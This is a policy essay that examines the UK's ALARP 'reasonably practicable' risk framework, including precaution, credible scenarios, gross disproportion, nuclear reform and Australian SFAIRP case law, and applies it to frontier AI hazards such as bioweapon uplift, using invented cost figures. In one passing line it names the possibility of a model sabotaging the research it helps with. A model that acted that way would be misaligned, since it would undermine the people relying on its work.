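For hazards with high scientific uncertainty, HSE uses the precautionary principle. The version that the United Nations adopted in 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. HSE applies the principle to health and safety under two conditions:

- There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote. The reason can come from evidence or from a plausible account of how the harm would happen.
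- The available information is so uncertain that nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue with an ordinary risk assessment.

An assessor can meet the first condition by showing that an activity resembles others known to carry a substantial risk, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation that has passed peer review where necessary.

Other British departments work with similar conditions. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the evidence behind proposed regulations, published a note on them in January 2020. It prefers direct evidence of the harm, then evidence from comparable activities, and accepts theory alone only in highly novel areas. In its view, a department with weak evidence should first make every effort to reduce the uncertainty, and can justify precaution only by showing that it is unlikely to be able to assess the risk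 before it is too late to intervene effectively. The RPC also expects departments to review precautionary decisions, possibly sooner than the five years usual for secondary legislation, which would be far too long for AI.

HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that the risk is absent, although it accepts that a persistent absence "may be indicative" after a thorough search. Under this rule, a developer could not call a model safe just because one round of tests found no danger. The rule does not specify how many rounds would count as thorough.

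HSE's recurring example of a novel hazard is genetic modification. Because the nature and scale of the risk from releasing modified organisms were so uncertain, HSE gave more weight to the severity of the possible consequences than to their probability. This did not lead to a general ban. The *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2000* required laboratories to follow 14 widely accepted principles of microbiological practice and occupational safety, and to update their practice as the science developed.

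The example shows that a regulator can demand strict controls before anyone has measured the risk, which is what many critics of ALARP want for AI. But the regulators of genetic modification had two advantages. Microbiologists already used accepted methods for handling dangerous natural organisms, so the law could refer to those methods. The regulations also covered organisms that people meant to keep contained, whereas AI companies build most of their models for the public to use.

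### Credible scenarios

Even when HSE takes a precautionary approach, it must decide how strict the controls should be. Where evidence is missing, it uses credible scenarios, which assume how the hazard could cause harm, how badly and how often. These range from a "most likely" worst case to the "worst case possible", depending on how uncertain the risk is. For example, if scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, HSE can assume that exposure does cause it and impose very stringent controls.

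A diagram in R2P2 shows how the assumptions change as assessors know less. When they have a reasonable idea of both likelihood and consequences, they do a conventional risk assessment and test its assumptions. When the likelihood is highly uncertain, they assume the event will happen and consider only its consequences. When the consequences are highly uncertain, they deliberately assign some. Where both are highly uncertain, the diagram has only the label "towards ignorance". HSE acknowledges that assumptions become impossible to test as uncertainty grows.

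HSE gives little help with choosing between a moderate scenario and an extreme one. It advises assessors to choose scenarios that reflect what could happen in reality, but they need scenarios because they do not know what could happen. It also warns against basing decisions on unrealistic worst cases, since this overestimates risks, alarms the public and can make safety disproportionately expensive.

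The word "credible" can also be abused. When HSE assessed the first safety reports under earlier regulations for major industrial hazards, it found that operators often left out rare but severe accidents, having dismissed them as "non credible" without justification.

### A worked example with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. The figures in this example are invented.

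The early steps of HSE's procedure work well. The developer has identified the hazard, so the problem is uncertainty rather than ignorance. Under the Science Museum ruling, the hazard counts as a risk even if no attack has occurred. There is a plausible route to harm, because a patient expert tutor could help a novice past mistakes that would otherwise end the project. If the novice trial described above is the best evidence available, the second condition for precaution is probably met too. A better trial would reduce the knowledge uncertainty, but it would be unethical to let a participant finish a weapon to test whether the paper exercise was a good guide.

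R2P2 also helps decide which safeguards to consider first. HSE prefers avoiding a hazard to controlling it, and does not accept that a company may pursue any activity just because controls for it exist. For nuclear plants, it prefers designs that stay safe without any response to a fault, then safeguards that are always in place, and lastly safeguards that have to start working after a fault. Applied to the model, this order would favour leaving dangerous material out of the training data, then giving only vetted users detailed help with biology, and lastly using a filter that has to recognise and block each dangerous request.

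Suppose the developer cannot remove the material without ruining the model for medical research, so it considers vetting users at a cost of £30 million a year. For simplicity, assume vetting would eliminate the risk. The table uses HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for each death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10.

| Scenario | Deaths | Assumed yearly chance | Yearly benefit of vetting | Most the developer must spend each year | Is vetting required? |
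|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small local attack | 10 | 1 in 100 | £100,000 | £1 million | No |
| Large attack on a city | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £5 million | £50 million | Yes |
| Pandemic | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | £1 billion | £10 billion | Yes |

The limit on spending varies by a factor of 10,000 depending only on which scenario is chosen. The developer may skip vetting under the small attack, but under the pandemic it would probably have to withhold the model if vetting did not work. Adding the three scenarios together does not avoid the choice, because the pandemic makes up more than 99% of the total. The result still depends on whether somebody accepts the pandemic as credible, and at what probability.

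HSE's instruction to assume that a very uncertain event will happen would make the yearly chances in the table irrelevant. Even the small attack would then justify spending £100 million, and vetting would be required in every scenario. This gives a clear answer only by ignoring likelihood, one of the two quantities that ALARP is supposed to weigh. Applied consistently, the instruction would require almost any safeguard against almost any serious harm that people could plausibly describe.

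The suspected carcinogen is an easier case because one cautious assumption resolves most of the uncertainty. Once HSE assumes that the chemical causes cancer, it can count the workers who handle it and measure their exposure. A regulator that assumes the model's help is enough to make a weapon still has to estimate how many people would try. The AI case therefore needs several assumptions, and people can choose each one to get the answer they prefer.

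The developer might object that vetting would only send attackers to a less careful competitor. HSE considers a similar argument about railways. Higher fares might push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. Government may take this into account, but a railway operator need not, because it does not control how people choose to travel. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's guidance for the nuclear industry, *Ways of Working* (2025), similarly limits the ALARP test to the risk and sacrifice associated with the duty holder's own business. On that reasoning, a developer could not use its competitors' carelessness to excuse its own. A drawback of this rule is that a safeguard could pass the test without making the public any safer.

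### The option of a ban

If no safeguard can bring a risk down to a tolerable level, HSE will consider a ban on either of two grounds. The risk may be so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident that any reasonable measure would work in practice. Alternatively, society may reject the activity even though experts think the controls are adequate, because most people doubt that companies will always apply them or believe that nobody should run the risk at all.

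The first ground could apply to a model whose users keep getting past its safeguards, and the second might apply even to a model with good safeguards. HSE's willingness to consider a ban therefore counters the criticism that ALARP always ends in permission to proceed.

HSE regards such cases as rare, however, and its examples are bans prompted by dangers that people already understood. It cites bans on 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose physical properties make exposure very difficult to control, on a group of lead glazes that had poisoned pottery workers, and on employing under-18s in certain work with lead. R2P2 permits a precautionary ban on a novel technology but contains no example of one.

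HSE also accepts that banning a hazard that is already widespread only partly solves the problem, and that someone still has to deal with what is already there, as when builders remove asbestos before demolishing a building. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, would be in a worse position because it cannot find and remove every copy. A ban would therefore be most useful before release, when the evidence is weakest.

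### The regulator's rules and the developer's duty

HSE wrote R2P2 to explain its own decisions, and stresses that companies should look elsewhere for guidance on theirs. It welcomes companies copying its approach, provided they allow for the difference between its decisions and their own. In 2024, HSE added that it would not expect the average duty holder to look at the document.

The difference affects how much caution the law requires of a company. HSE does its own assessments early and in depth, often to develop standards of good practice, and may consider effects on society as a whole. A company's assessment is usually narrower. The company considers the harm its work might do to individuals and uses good practice to identify what the law requires. It has to consider wider public concerns only to the extent HSE has told it how.

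This arrangement makes sense for a factory. HSE can study a suspect chemical, choose a cautious scenario and set an exposure limit, which the factory can then follow without considering scenarios itself. Frontier AI has no established standards that could turn a regulator's cautious assumptions into requirements for developers. A developer that adopted ALARP voluntarily would have to choose its own scenario, and in the example above it would save £30 million a year by deciding that only the small attack was credible.

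Some of HSE's caution applies directly to companies. HSE would expect a major-hazard site to consider a severe earthquake, however unlikely, because it could trigger an even greater disaster. The guidance for those sites also lists R2P2 among the documents that inform ALARP decisions. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, an older HSE guide for inspectors, commits HSE to a precautionary approach where the potential consequences are high, with more weight on sound engineering and operational practice.

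Ignorance is harder for either party to deal with. HSE responds by involving a wide range of disciplines and interested groups, and by being as open as possible so that others can challenge its thinking early. To support this, it devoted about a quarter of its resources in 2001 to information and intelligence on risk. Wide consultation would probably help with AI too, since a virologist or a police officer may see dangers that a software engineer would miss. But consultation cannot show that the list of hazards is complete, and HSE does not claim that it can.

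Openness also creates risks when the hazard is a weapon. A developer that published exactly how its model might help an attacker would invite useful criticism but also help attackers. It could consult a small group of cleared experts instead, but it would then lose some of the breadth that makes consultation useful when a hazard is poorly understood.

### What HSE has kept

In June 2025, while reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, HSE announced that it was moving the tolerability framework from R2P2 to web pages and did not intend to change the framework's principles. *How HSE regulates*, published since then, confirms that HSE still relies on the framework and that the principles "have not altered". Readers still have to consult the 2001 R2P2 document in the National Archives for the details.

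The new text has little on uncertainty. HSE mentions using "futures approaches" to make policies robust to the uncertain paths innovation may take, but does not explain what these involve. HSE can also order an inquiry into a very serious incident where the risks may be poorly understood, as it did after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot. The text does not discuss credible scenarios or the precautionary principle. However, HSE lists the UK government's *Principles of Managing Risks to the Public* among the good practice it follows, and these retain the precautionary principle.

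HSE recognises that AI could create or increase risks at work and is still developing its regulatory approach. The minutes of its January 2026 board meeting record that the law requires duty holders to identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI. For now, companies must therefore make the first judgement about an uncertain AI risk at work, although R2P2 was never meant to guide them.

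Nuclear policy, where the framework began, is moving towards less caution. *Ways of Working* warns that safety margins and conservative assumptions can accumulate in assessments of very unlikely events, and asks companies and regulators to keep the actual risk of harm in mind. In March 2026, ministers promised an independent expert panel to review how people interpret the tolerability framework in the nuclear industry, according to Parallel Parliament's record of their statement, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026).

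The concern about accumulated caution is reasonable. If an assessor doubles the assumed deaths, the assumed chance and the disproportion factor to be safe, the spending limit rises eightfold. Someone assessing the biological weapon example lacks the failure rates that nuclear engineers have, so they cannot tell whether an eightfold margin is excessive or much too small.

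## Vagueness and inconsistency in judging gross disproportion

After a duty holder has estimated a risk and the cost of reducing it, somebody has to decide whether that cost is grossly disproportionate. The 1974 Act neither uses nor defines that phrase. Critics complain that two competent people can therefore apply the test to the same plant and disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from the disproportion factor, but much more comes from the estimates it multiplies.

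### How large is "gross"?

British regulators have never set a fixed figure for the disproportion factor. HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites gives 10 as a "suggested" upper limit and states that nobody has worked out how the factor should rise with the risk. Pipeline operators have used factors as high as 30. In the nuclear industry, the usual factor is 10 for a plant at the limit of what the regulator will accept, falling to 1 where the risk becomes broadly acceptable. Those figures come from *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report of a taskforce that the government set up to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper.

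The disproportion factor also jumps at the boundary between the lowest and middle risk bands. Under the HSE guidance, the factor is at least 1 throughout the middle band, because anything lower would be a bias against safety. In the lowest band, HSE assumes that a duty holder who follows good practice need do no more, apart from considering obvious and cheap measures, so the factor drops to zero. No analyst could reliably distinguish a site that exposes its neighbours to a yearly risk of 1.1 in a million from one at 0.9 in a million, but the first might have to spend £1 million to avert £1 million of harm, while the second could decline to do so.

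The courts have not agreed on the word "gross" either. In *Baker*, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", which requires only that the employer do everything reasonably practicable. The taskforce found that some people treat his remark as binding and others do not. In the chemical plant example, this could decide whether the plant has to pay £90,000 for a shut-off system that averts £10,000 of harm. It must if the factor is 10, but probably need not if the law requires only ordinary proportion.

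### Where ordinary cost-benefit analysis would stop

Economists have a more basic objection, which is that the gross disproportion rule appears to conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which supports safety improvements only up to the point where the cost of a further improvement equals its benefit. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the factor. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve the apparent conflict in *ALARP*.

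Suppose an AI company expects its model to cause £8 million of harm a year. Each safeguard it could add costs £1 million a year and halves the remaining harm, so the first prevents £4 million, the second £2 million, and the third £1 million.

| Rule | Safeguards the company must buy | Yearly cost | Yearly harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | 3 | £3 million | £1 million |
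| ALARP with a factor of 3 | 4 | £4 million | £500,000 |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | 6 | £6 million | £125,000 |
| ALARP with a factor of 30 | 7 | £7 million | £62,500 |

With a factor of 10, the company spends £3 million more than it would under cost-benefit analysis and averts only another £875,000 of harm. An economist would say the £3 million could have done more good elsewhere, perhaps by preventing more deaths on the roads.

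One reply is that the company would keep whatever it saved rather than spend it on roads, while strangers bear the harm, so a bias in the strangers' favour seems fair. Another is that the factor of 10 is a margin for error, because the estimate of harm may be too low. Multiplying the benefit by 10 has the same effect as assuming that the model causes £80 million of harm and then doing an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

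That second reply is the better one for AI, but it doesn't fit how HSE sets the factor. A margin for error should grow as the estimate becomes less reliable, whereas HSE's factor grows with the level of risk, however well that risk has been measured. A machine with a long and bad accident record would get a large factor, and a new AI model whose risk somebody has guessed to be low would get a small one, although the guess is much more likely to be wrong.

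### How far apart are the estimates?

The calculation for the chemical plant used a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a £40 million accident. In the table below, only that chance changes, so the 25 years and the factor of 10 stay the same.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Benefit of preventing it | Most the plant must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | £100 | £1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | £1,000 | £10,000 |
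| 1 in 100,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1 million | £10 million |

The spending limit ranges from £1,000 to £10 million depending on the frequency chosen, a ten-thousandfold difference. Changing the disproportion factor from 1 to 30 raises the limit only thirtyfold.

Experts can disagree very widely in practice. In ASSURANCE, a European project that reported in 2002, seven teams of risk analysts separately assessed the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed by orders of magnitude, even though ammonia is a familiar chemical and the plant used ordinary tanks and pipes. Teams that ranked the accidents by probability could also reach quite different conclusions from those that ranked them by consequences. In an earlier European exercise, eleven teams had also disagreed widely.

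Such disagreement matters less when a team is only ranking safeguards. A team that overestimates every frequency by a factor of 100 can still rank them correctly, because the error affects them all equally. The error doesn't cancel when the team compares a safeguard's benefit with the money it costs, as the gross disproportion test requires.

An assessor who accepts the whole range still has to choose one number to use. *Interpreting ALARP*, a 2013 conference paper by Menon, Bloomfield and Clement of the safety consultancy Adelard, reports no consensus on whether that should be the worst-case estimate or the expected one. Suppose the plant's assessor considers the five frequencies in the table equally likely. The middle one gives a limit of £100,000. Their average, about 1 in 4,500, gives £2.2 million, nine-tenths of which comes from the most pessimistic figure. The worst case gives £10 million.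 A £1 million shut-off system is therefore optional if the assessor uses the middle frequency but compulsory if they use the average or the worst case, and they can defend any of the three choices.

The range leaves some decisions clear. On every estimate in the table, the plant must buy a £500 alarm and can refuse a £20 million rebuild. *Ways of Working*, the nuclear industry's principles on applying ALARP, therefore accepts order-of-magnitude estimates in place of detailed analysis. This is sensible when the cost is well outside the disputed range, but it helps less when the range covers nearly everything a duty holder might seriously consider buying.

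Are estimates for AI any tighter? In one respect they could be. A developer can send a model a million test requests and count how often its filter fails, whereas nobody can burst a million ammonia tanks. But the failure rate is only one part of the estimate. Suppose that between 10 and 1,000 people a year try to get help with an attack, that the filter fails between 1 and 2 times in 1,000, and that each failure has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a real attack. (The figures are invented, and each person tries once.) The expected number of attacks is then

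lowest: 10 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 a year

highest: 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year

The highest figure is 20,000 times the lowest, a wider range than in the chemical plant table. Measuring the filter perfectly would only halve that ratio. The other two quantities depend on people outside the company, and more testing of the model would provide little information about them.

Forecasts of the worst outcomes also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%. Individual forecasts differed by much more than this eightfold gap between medians. The two groups had months to persuade each other but changed their forecasts very little. Those forecasts predate today's models, which may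 have changed some minds.

### When every part passes and the whole fails

A complex system has many hazards, and engineers usually deal with them one at a time. Menon and colleagues examined real safety arguments from several industries and kept finding the same pattern: the risk from each hazard is ALARP, therefore the risk from the system is ALARP. The arguments typically gave no justification for that step. Menon and colleagues write the assumption semi-formally as

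ALARP(X + Y + Z …) = ALARP(X) + ALARP(Y) …

where X, Y and Z are the separate hazards. They then list circumstances in which it is false.

A plant may rely on the same operator to respond to several hazards. When each hazard is assessed separately, the operator is judged able to cope. If several occur together, the operator cannot attend to them all and may not deal properly with any of them.

An AI company could make this mistake when deciding how many people should review its alerts. Suppose one reviewer can check 60 alerts an hour. The team responsible for cyberattacks expects at most 40 an hour, and so does the team responsible for data leaks. Each team correctly concludes from its own figures that a second reviewer would add nothing, so any salary would be grossly disproportionate. But neither team has assessed an attack that also leaks data, which is the only case where a second reviewer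 would help. During such an attack, 80 alerts arrive in an hour and 20 go unread.

Shared costs can produce the same result. A £1 million monitoring tool might avert £60,000 of harm from each of three hazards. With a disproportion factor of 10, the limit for each hazard is £600,000, so a company that assesses the hazards separately doesn't have to buy the tool. If it assesses them together, the benefit is £180,000 and the limit is £1.8 million, so it does. Menon and colleagues make the same point about software analysis tools, which may be too expensive for one system but worthwhile across several.

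A safeguard against one hazard may also worsen another. Their example is fire protection on a submarine that makes drowning more likely.

Conversely, a whole system can be ALARP even though one part of it is not. Menon and colleagues describe a military system with separate teams for training and operations. Realistic training is more dangerous than training in daylight and is not ALARP on its own. It may still be right, because it prepares people for manoeuvres that would otherwise kill them later. Testing an AI model with its safeguards off involves a similar trade-off. If the testing team has to justify its risk in isolation, it may choose a milder test and pass a greater danger on to the public.

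Their remedy is to define ALARP for complete designs. Rearranged slightly, the definition is that a design with cost C and risk R is ALARP if nobody has identified an alternative, with cost C′ and a lower risk R′, that is either cheaper or satisfies

(R − R′) / (C′ − C) > f

The left side is the amount of risk that each extra pound removes, and f is the smallest amount that makes spending that pound compulsory. If R is expected harm measured in pounds, f is 1 divided by the disproportion factor. A factor of 10 means that the duty holder must keep spending while each extra pound averts more than 10p of harm.

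The definition removes the error about parts and wholes, and *Ways of Working* similarly advises duty holders and regulators to consider the whole facility before judging individual elements. Applying the definition still requires a value for f and an estimate of every R. More than one design can satisfy it. For example, a company might be able to protect either businesses from hacking or teenagers from harmful advice, at the same cost and with the same total risk, and ALARP would not determine which it should choose. Menon and colleagues suggest either giving every group a similar improvement or concentrating on whoever faces the highest risk, but the law requires neither approach.

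### Judgement or negotiation?

If the arithmetic allows several answers, people have to choose one. Melchers (2001), in *On the ALARP approach to risk management*, objected that the criteria they use are not subject to public scrutiny, and that the outcome can look as if the company and its regulator negotiated it.

This criticism has some merit. In its withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites, HSE expects assessors to disagree about whether an operator has demonstrated ALARP, and tells them to resolve their differences "at the appropriate management level". *Ways of Working* recommends that companies and regulators aim for consensus on when "enough evidence is enough". It calls the participants "stakeholders" but limits the term to companies and regulators, which excludes people who live near a plant.

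The defence is that the public can influence the rules even if it is absent when regulators apply them. In the summer of 2026, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, held an eight-week consultation on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. Anyone with an interest in nuclear safety could take part, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Expert regulators can also question a company's engineering in more detail than people at a public meeting could, and they would struggle to learn why the company rejected a safeguard without some discussion with it.

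Negotiating with a competent regulator that represents the public is a reasonable way to settle a vague standard. A frontier developer that adopts ALARP voluntarily has no such regulator to negotiate with. It chooses the disproportion factor, the frequency and how much evidence is enough, and outsiders see its reasoning only if the developer publishes it.

### How much do good practice and case law settle?

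Defenders of ALARP think critics exaggerate the problem by concentrating on the calculation, which most duty holders avoid by following good practice. *Ways of Working* advises that a company may be able to rely on definitive good practice for a hazard, without any new study, if regulators have accepted that practice elsewhere. Courts deal with the remaining cases, as they do with other vague standards such as reasonable care. On this view, gross disproportion is no vaguer than much of the law, and the uncertainty affects only a few unusual decisions.

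This answer works well for machine guards and ladders, but less well for dangerous technologies, even old ones. Miller points out that high-consequence industries have very little legal precedent. Disasters are rare, so judges seldom have to decide how much a company should have spent to prevent one. The leading cases mostly concern one injured or dead person and a cheap, visible precaution. They offer little guidance on whether a company should spend £50 million to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

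Some parts of AI safety have established practice. A developer that wants to stop thieves from copying its model can use the same access controls and encryption as a bank, and would find it hard to justify leaving them out. Much less established practice exists for stopping a model from sabotaging the research it helps with. Menon and colleagues recommend checking whether enough good practice exists in every area that an ALARP claim covers. A frontier developer that did this would find most of the gaps among the newest hazards, where the estimates are also worst.

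Somebody also has to decide what counts as good practice. ONR's 2026 policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, stresses that good practice is a regulatory concept that no law prescribes. ONR's inspectors may draw on approved codes, official guidance, and industry and international sources. This flexibility depends on having inspectors, because without them a developer could describe whatever its competitors do as good practice.

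A new industry can borrow some of its standards. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* ties the regulator's tolerance for risk to that of other high-hazard industries in Britain, and takes account of other launching countries. Its limits on individual risk are consistent with HSE's three bands. An AI regulator could adopt the same bands now to decide how much risk to permit, but it would still have to find out how much risk a model poses.

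### Excessive caution in the nuclear industry

Most critics worry that a company will exploit a vague test to do too little, but in Britain's nuclear industry the complaint is that companies do too much. *Ways of Working* records that people find it hard to tell when they have enough evidence, and that some therefore make disproportionately cautious decisions, which can add cost and delay or increase another risk. In its interim findings, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that many people it consulted blamed a culture of risk aversion on disputes over "reasonably practicable".

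Its final report gives examples from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese-backed design that went through British assessment. Some ONR inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B as good practice, although the two reactors are fundamentally different. One alternative involved a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original layout after considerable delay and expense.

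The designers also added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation, at what the taskforce calls great expense for a negligible gain. The filters reduced emissions by an amount equal to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public's limit of 1 millisievert a year, the saving is 0.0001 millisieverts. On the standard assumption that each millisievert adds 0.005% to a person's chance of a fatal cancer, the filters cut the yearly risk to someone who would have received that dose by

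0.0001 × 0.00005 = 0.000000005, or 1 in 200 million

Even if a million people had received it every year, the filters would have prevented only one death in 200 years. At HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million per death, that benefit is worth £5,000 a year, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises the spending limit to £50,000 a year. Under ALARP, the designers would probably not have had to fit the filters, provided someone had done this calculation and defended it.

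The taskforce found that companies rarely argue that a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Most of their ALARP assessments are qualitative and make little use of cost-benefit analysis. Many companies prefer to add the safeguard because they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more. The safeguard may then become good practice for the next plant, so expectations rise with no clear link to the risk. When HSE, which then regulated nuclear safety, updated its nuclear assessment principles in 2006, it lowered some dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because radiation had turned out to be more dangerous. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue for proportionate earthquake protection on one new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

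These examples come from one side of the dispute. The taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. It also left out direct references for its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, so readers cannot easily check whether the filters or the ramp were typical. Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), by the academics Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, argues that the drive for reform rests on assumption and plays down safety risks. The explanation for the examples is still plausible, because a reactor company needs ONR's approval, and when it is unsure what will satisfy the regulator, offering more is the safest course for its business.

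An AI developer that needs nobody's approval has the opposite incentive. Uncertainty about what ALARP requires does not hurt it unless something goes wrong, while each extra safeguard takes money and time immediately. The same vague test could therefore lead to too much spending on reactor safety and too little on AI safety. Rising expectations would also be easier to justify for AI than for reactors, since a more capable model may be more dangerous than its predecessor.

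### Will a legal definition help?

The taskforce wanted the government to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. A decision-maker would consider the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the harm it could do and to how many people, the cost and difficulty of the measure, any relevant official policy, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025) observes in a law firm note, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, that the change would matter well beyond the nuclear industry.

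The proposal would remove the dispute over the word "gross" but replace it with an unweighted list of considerations, so two people could agree on every item and still reach different conclusions. The last item would be especially useful to AI developers, who could argue that a safeguard is disproportionate if it delays a valuable model. The proposal also drops the presumption in favour of safety that gives ALARP some force when the estimates are poor.

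The UK government chose a narrower change. Its March response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers by the end of the year, without reducing the protection of workers or the public. But the response reverses the test, calling for measures whose benefit is not grossly disproportionate to their cost. Read literally, that would excuse a company from adopting a cheap safeguard that would save many lives.

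Ministers also want to revisit ONR's dose target for the public, below which inspectors would not normally press for further reductions. ONR derives the target by dividing HSE's one-in-a-million risk by the 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, which gives 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives well over a hundred times as much, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The government argues that the target leads regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefit. But it is keeping the standard model of radiation risk, under which any reduction in dose has some benefit, however small. Its objection must therefore be that the benefit is too small to justify the cost, which is a judgement ALARP already requires.

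The reforms are late. The expert panel that ministers promised was due to report on tolerable risk by June 2026. According to a Centre for British Progress assessment described in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026), some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue by the end of September. ONR expects to publish its revised assessment principles in December.

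A statutory definition could settle whether the disproportion factor is 1, 10 or 30. That would help reactor designers because they can estimate many of their risks from operating records. A frontier model developer would still face the 20,000-fold range in the example above, even if the factor were fixed at 10.

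## Two readings of the duty, as precaution or as target risk

A developer that cannot reliably estimate a model's risk could start with the safeguards instead. Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis, two Melbourne engineers, think Australian law already requires this. In *SFAIRP vs ALARP*, an episode of their podcast, they argue that SFAIRP and ALARP are different tests and that only SFAIRP is the law.

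On their account, someone following ALARP estimates a risk, compares it with a target, and adds safeguards until the estimate falls below the target. Nadine Cranenburgh, who summarised their textbook for Engineers Australia, adds that organisations choose their targets subjectively, so the targets differ. Someone following SFAIRP lists every practicable precaution, starting with those that eliminate the hazard, then those that make an accident less likely, then those that limit the damage. The duty holder must at least follow good practice, then test every other precaution on the list and have a good reason for leaving any out.

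Robinson blames the target approach on Sir Frank Layfield's work on tolerable risk, which he thinks was an attempt to make risk a scientific quantity. Robinson admits he was "probably guilty of this too". He argues that if risk were a physical quantity, two experts who assessed the same site would get the same answer, and that they never do. The ASSURANCE project supports his argument, since its seven teams got different answers for the same ammonia plant.

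R2A's *Public comment response form* (2022), a submission from the pair's consultancy to a review of the rules for major-hazard sites, applies the distinction to the land around a chemical plant. A planner with a target would calculate the yearly risk and keep buildings out of the area where it exceeds 1 in a million. R2A counters that people could live safely right next to the plant in a reinforced concrete bunker with its own oxygen supply, though the bunker would be ugly and hugely expensive.

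So the precautionary reading is not always more restrictive. By the same reasoning, a developer could run a very dangerous model if it confined the model well enough. But whether the bunker is good enough depends partly on how likely it is to fail, which R2A's example leaves out.

Other Australian engineers share the pair's view. Engineers Australia announced a safety case guideline from its Risk Engineering Society that relies on precaution instead of the usual probability approach, and warned that engineers who keep using the older method "do so at their peril". Critics have questioned the distinction online, but R2A stands by it.

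### The statutes and Wyong v Shirt

The pair rely partly on the wording of Australia's work safety laws. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, points to section 3(2) of the model Work Health and Safety Act, which aims to give workers and others the highest level of protection that is reasonably practicable. Every state except Victoria has adopted the model law, and Victoria's own Act has a similar provision. Procter (2019), in *Compliance vs. Due Diligence*, makes the same argument for railways. Like section 3(2), section 46 of the Rail Safety National Law mentions no target. It requires duty holders to eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and to minimise those they cannot reasonably eliminate.

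Their main case is *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). An inexperienced water-skier saw signs reading "deep water" and wrongly believed the water in front of them was deep. He had an accident that left him quadriplegic, and a jury found for him. The High Court upheld the verdict by four to one, according to Lawlife's *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt (1980) 146 CLR 40*. Justice Mason said a court should first ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, and then what that person would have done about it. The answer to the second question depends on how bad and how probable the harm is, the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of preventing it, and the defendant's other responsibilities.

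Procter observes that this test sets no tolerable level of risk. In *Turner v South Australia* (1982), Chief Justice Gibbs held that failing to guard against a foreseeable risk is generally negligent if the precaution involves "little difficulty or expense", even when the risk is not great. The risk only has to be more than remote or fanciful. A company could therefore be negligent even if its risk was below its own target.

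But probability is on Mason's list, and it can decide a case. In *Roads and Traffic Authority v Dederer* (2007), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a 14-year-old who was partially paralysed after diving from a bridge into a shallow estuary. People had been jumping off the bridge for about 40 years despite signs forbidding it, with no recorded injuries. The lower courts thought the road authority should have changed the handrail, for about A$108,000, and installed new fencing, for about A$150,000. Justice Gummow said they had considered how often people jumped instead of how often anyone got hurt. He judged the probability of injury to be low, and the authority won.

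The number of people who ask a model for help with a weapon is likewise a poor predictor of how many attacks will follow. An AI developer also has no 40-year record as evidence that such requests are usually harmless.

Gummow repeated another judge's warning that a defendant will almost always lose if the court compares the cost of a cheap precaution with a disaster that has already happened. A developer would make the same mistake in advance if it compared the price of each safeguard with the worst attack it could imagine and ignored how likely that attack was.

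Taken alone, *Shirt* favours safety less than *Edwards* does. Mason described an ordinary balance and did not require the cost to be grossly disproportionate. Section 47 of the rail law does include gross disproportion, but it requires duty holders to assess the extent of the risk before they consider cost. The likelihood of harm comes first on its list of relevant matters.

### The regulators' reply

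HSE treats the two terms as the same test, and its gross disproportion rule already contains the presumption Robinson and Francis want. HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites adds that a duty holder with several reasonably practicable options must implement all of them, and may not choose a less protective one because it is much cheaper. On this view, a duty holder who stops reducing risk on reaching a target has misapplied ALARP.

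Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) largely agrees. In *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), it states that the two terms generally call for the same tests. Although ONRSR thus rejects the pair's distinction, it accepts most of what they want. It encourages companies to set risk criteria but does not let them ignore a risk merely because it is small. Where estimates are uncertain, it recommends assuming that a company should adopt a safeguard unless there is "a compelling case" against it.

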